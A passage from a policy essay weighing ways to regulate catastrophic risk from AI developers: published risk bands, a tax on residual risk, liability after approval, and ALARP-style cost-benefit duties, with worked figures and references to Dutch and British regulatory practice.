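Small differences between published estimates wouldn't mean much even then. Suppose one developer's true risk is half another's, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, as in the earlier examples. The estimates would put the two in the wrong order about 16% of the time, or 31% if the standard deviation were 1. Assessors could instead publish broad bands, such as one for each tenfold difference in risk, which would also reveal less to attackers than detailed results would.

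Developers would have reason to train their models to do well on the published tests and neglect everything else, as some car makers neglected the passenger's side when crash tests covered only the driver's side. The approach also works only if people care about the results. Customers have little to gain from a smaller chance of a pandemic, so most of the pressure would have to come from staff, insurers, investors and politicians.

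### Charging for the remaining risk

A tax on risk gives a developer a reason to keep reducing risk below the approved limit, because every reduction lowers its tax bill. Jongejan explains the standard version, in which a company pays a tax equal to the harm that each additional unit of risk imposes on others. In the worked example, the tax would be $10 trillion multiplied by the yearly probability of catastrophe. A developer at 0.01% would pay $1 billion a year. It would spend $35 million to halve that bill, and would keep reducing its risk to about 0.0005%.

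The charge also helps when a loss would be too large for the developer to pay. No developer could pay $10 trillion after a catastrophe, but a large one might be able to pay $1 billion a year beforehand. If the developer were also liable for the damage, the government would need to reduce the charge because, as Jongejan points out, a company facing both in full would cut back too far.

Of the four designs, this one depends most on an accurate risk estimate. A market in sulphur dioxide allowances was possible because power plants could measure their emissions in tons. An AI developer's charge would instead depend on the assessors' estimate, and a developer that persuaded them to lower it from 0.01% to 0.001% would save $900 million a year without making anything safer. Every developer would always gain from a lower estimate under a charge, whereas a developer that already met a simple limit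 would gain nothing from one. Jongejan acknowledges that such taxes are difficult and costly to design, and thinks a patchwork of policies may work better in practice.

### Keeping liability after approval

The government could also approve a level of risk but still let people sue developers who meet it and cause harm. Kottenhagen and Kottenhagen-Edzes write that under Dutch law, a person who complies with a statutory duty can still act unlawfully by violating someone's rights or breaching a duty of care. Jongejan cites Arcuri's argument, similar to Shavell's, that regulation and liability make up for each other's weaknesses. Regulators struggle to keep up with new technology, and companies are reluctant to tell them everything.

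This is the easiest of the four designs to adopt because nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in advance. But after a harm occurs, a court has to establish its cause and the amount of damage. That may be simple if an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, and very hard if a terrorist used several models over a year.

A developer could reduce its exposure to liability by putting its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets, or by avoiding records that might help someone sue. Compulsory insurance would counter the first tactic, and a Dutch government committee recommended full compulsory insurance for companies with major industrial hazards. However, insurers may be unable to cover the largest AI losses, and nobody could enforce liability after a catastrophe that left no working courts.

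### When further reduction isn't worth the cost

Requiring ever lower risk can waste money that would do more good elsewhere. In the ALARP example, the last four compulsory halvings cost $139 million a year and prevent only $59 million of expected harm. Jongejan argues that a risk can be "too low" because risk is a by-product of something useful. Eliminating the risk from power plants would mean closing them. He thinks it is sometimes reasonable to let risks rise.

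The objection is weaker if the developer would otherwise keep the money, because excusing it from the last four halvings of risk wouldn't then move $139 million to pandemic preparedness. A charge on risk would at least give the government some money to spend on more urgent dangers. A high disproportion factor is also easier to defend while risk estimates are unreliable, and the government could lower the factor as the estimates improve.

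Safety work can also delay benefits, which the British test largely leaves out. HSE tells its inspectors to count only costs that fall on the company itself. If a safeguard delayed a model that could speed up medical research, the harm to patients who had to wait wouldn't count as a cost. An AI regulator could decide to include that harm, but developers would then have a strong incentive to exaggerate the medical benefits of their models.

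Competition can change what an ALARP duty requires, even if only the developer's own costs count. Suppose a safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected harm but delay a model by three months, and the model would earn $10 billion over its life. If customers wait, the developer loses only the interest on that money, about $88 million at 3.5% a year, so it must adopt the safeguard. If they switch to a rival for good, it loses the full $10 billion, which is 20 times the benefit, so it can refuse. If a rule made every developer wait, much of that income would be delayed rather than lost. An ALARP duty would therefore require more if it bound the whole industry.

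If the law set no number and required only what was reasonable, a developer and a regulator could argue about each safeguard for months while people used the model. British inspectors can usually avoid such arguments by citing established standards, but AI has few of these. Britain also sets an upper limit for nuclear risk. If a plant exceeds it, the Office for Nuclear Regulation considers shutting the plant down, and the operator can continue only by showing that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. An AI regulator would need a similar limit to stop a dangerous release quickly, even if it also required developers to reduce risk below that limit.

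An AI regulator has less need for a lower limit below which it stops asking for improvements. Such a limit saves inspectors' time in an industry with hundreds of sites, but there are few frontier developers. A model's risk may also appear to be far below the limit only because of favourable assumptions.
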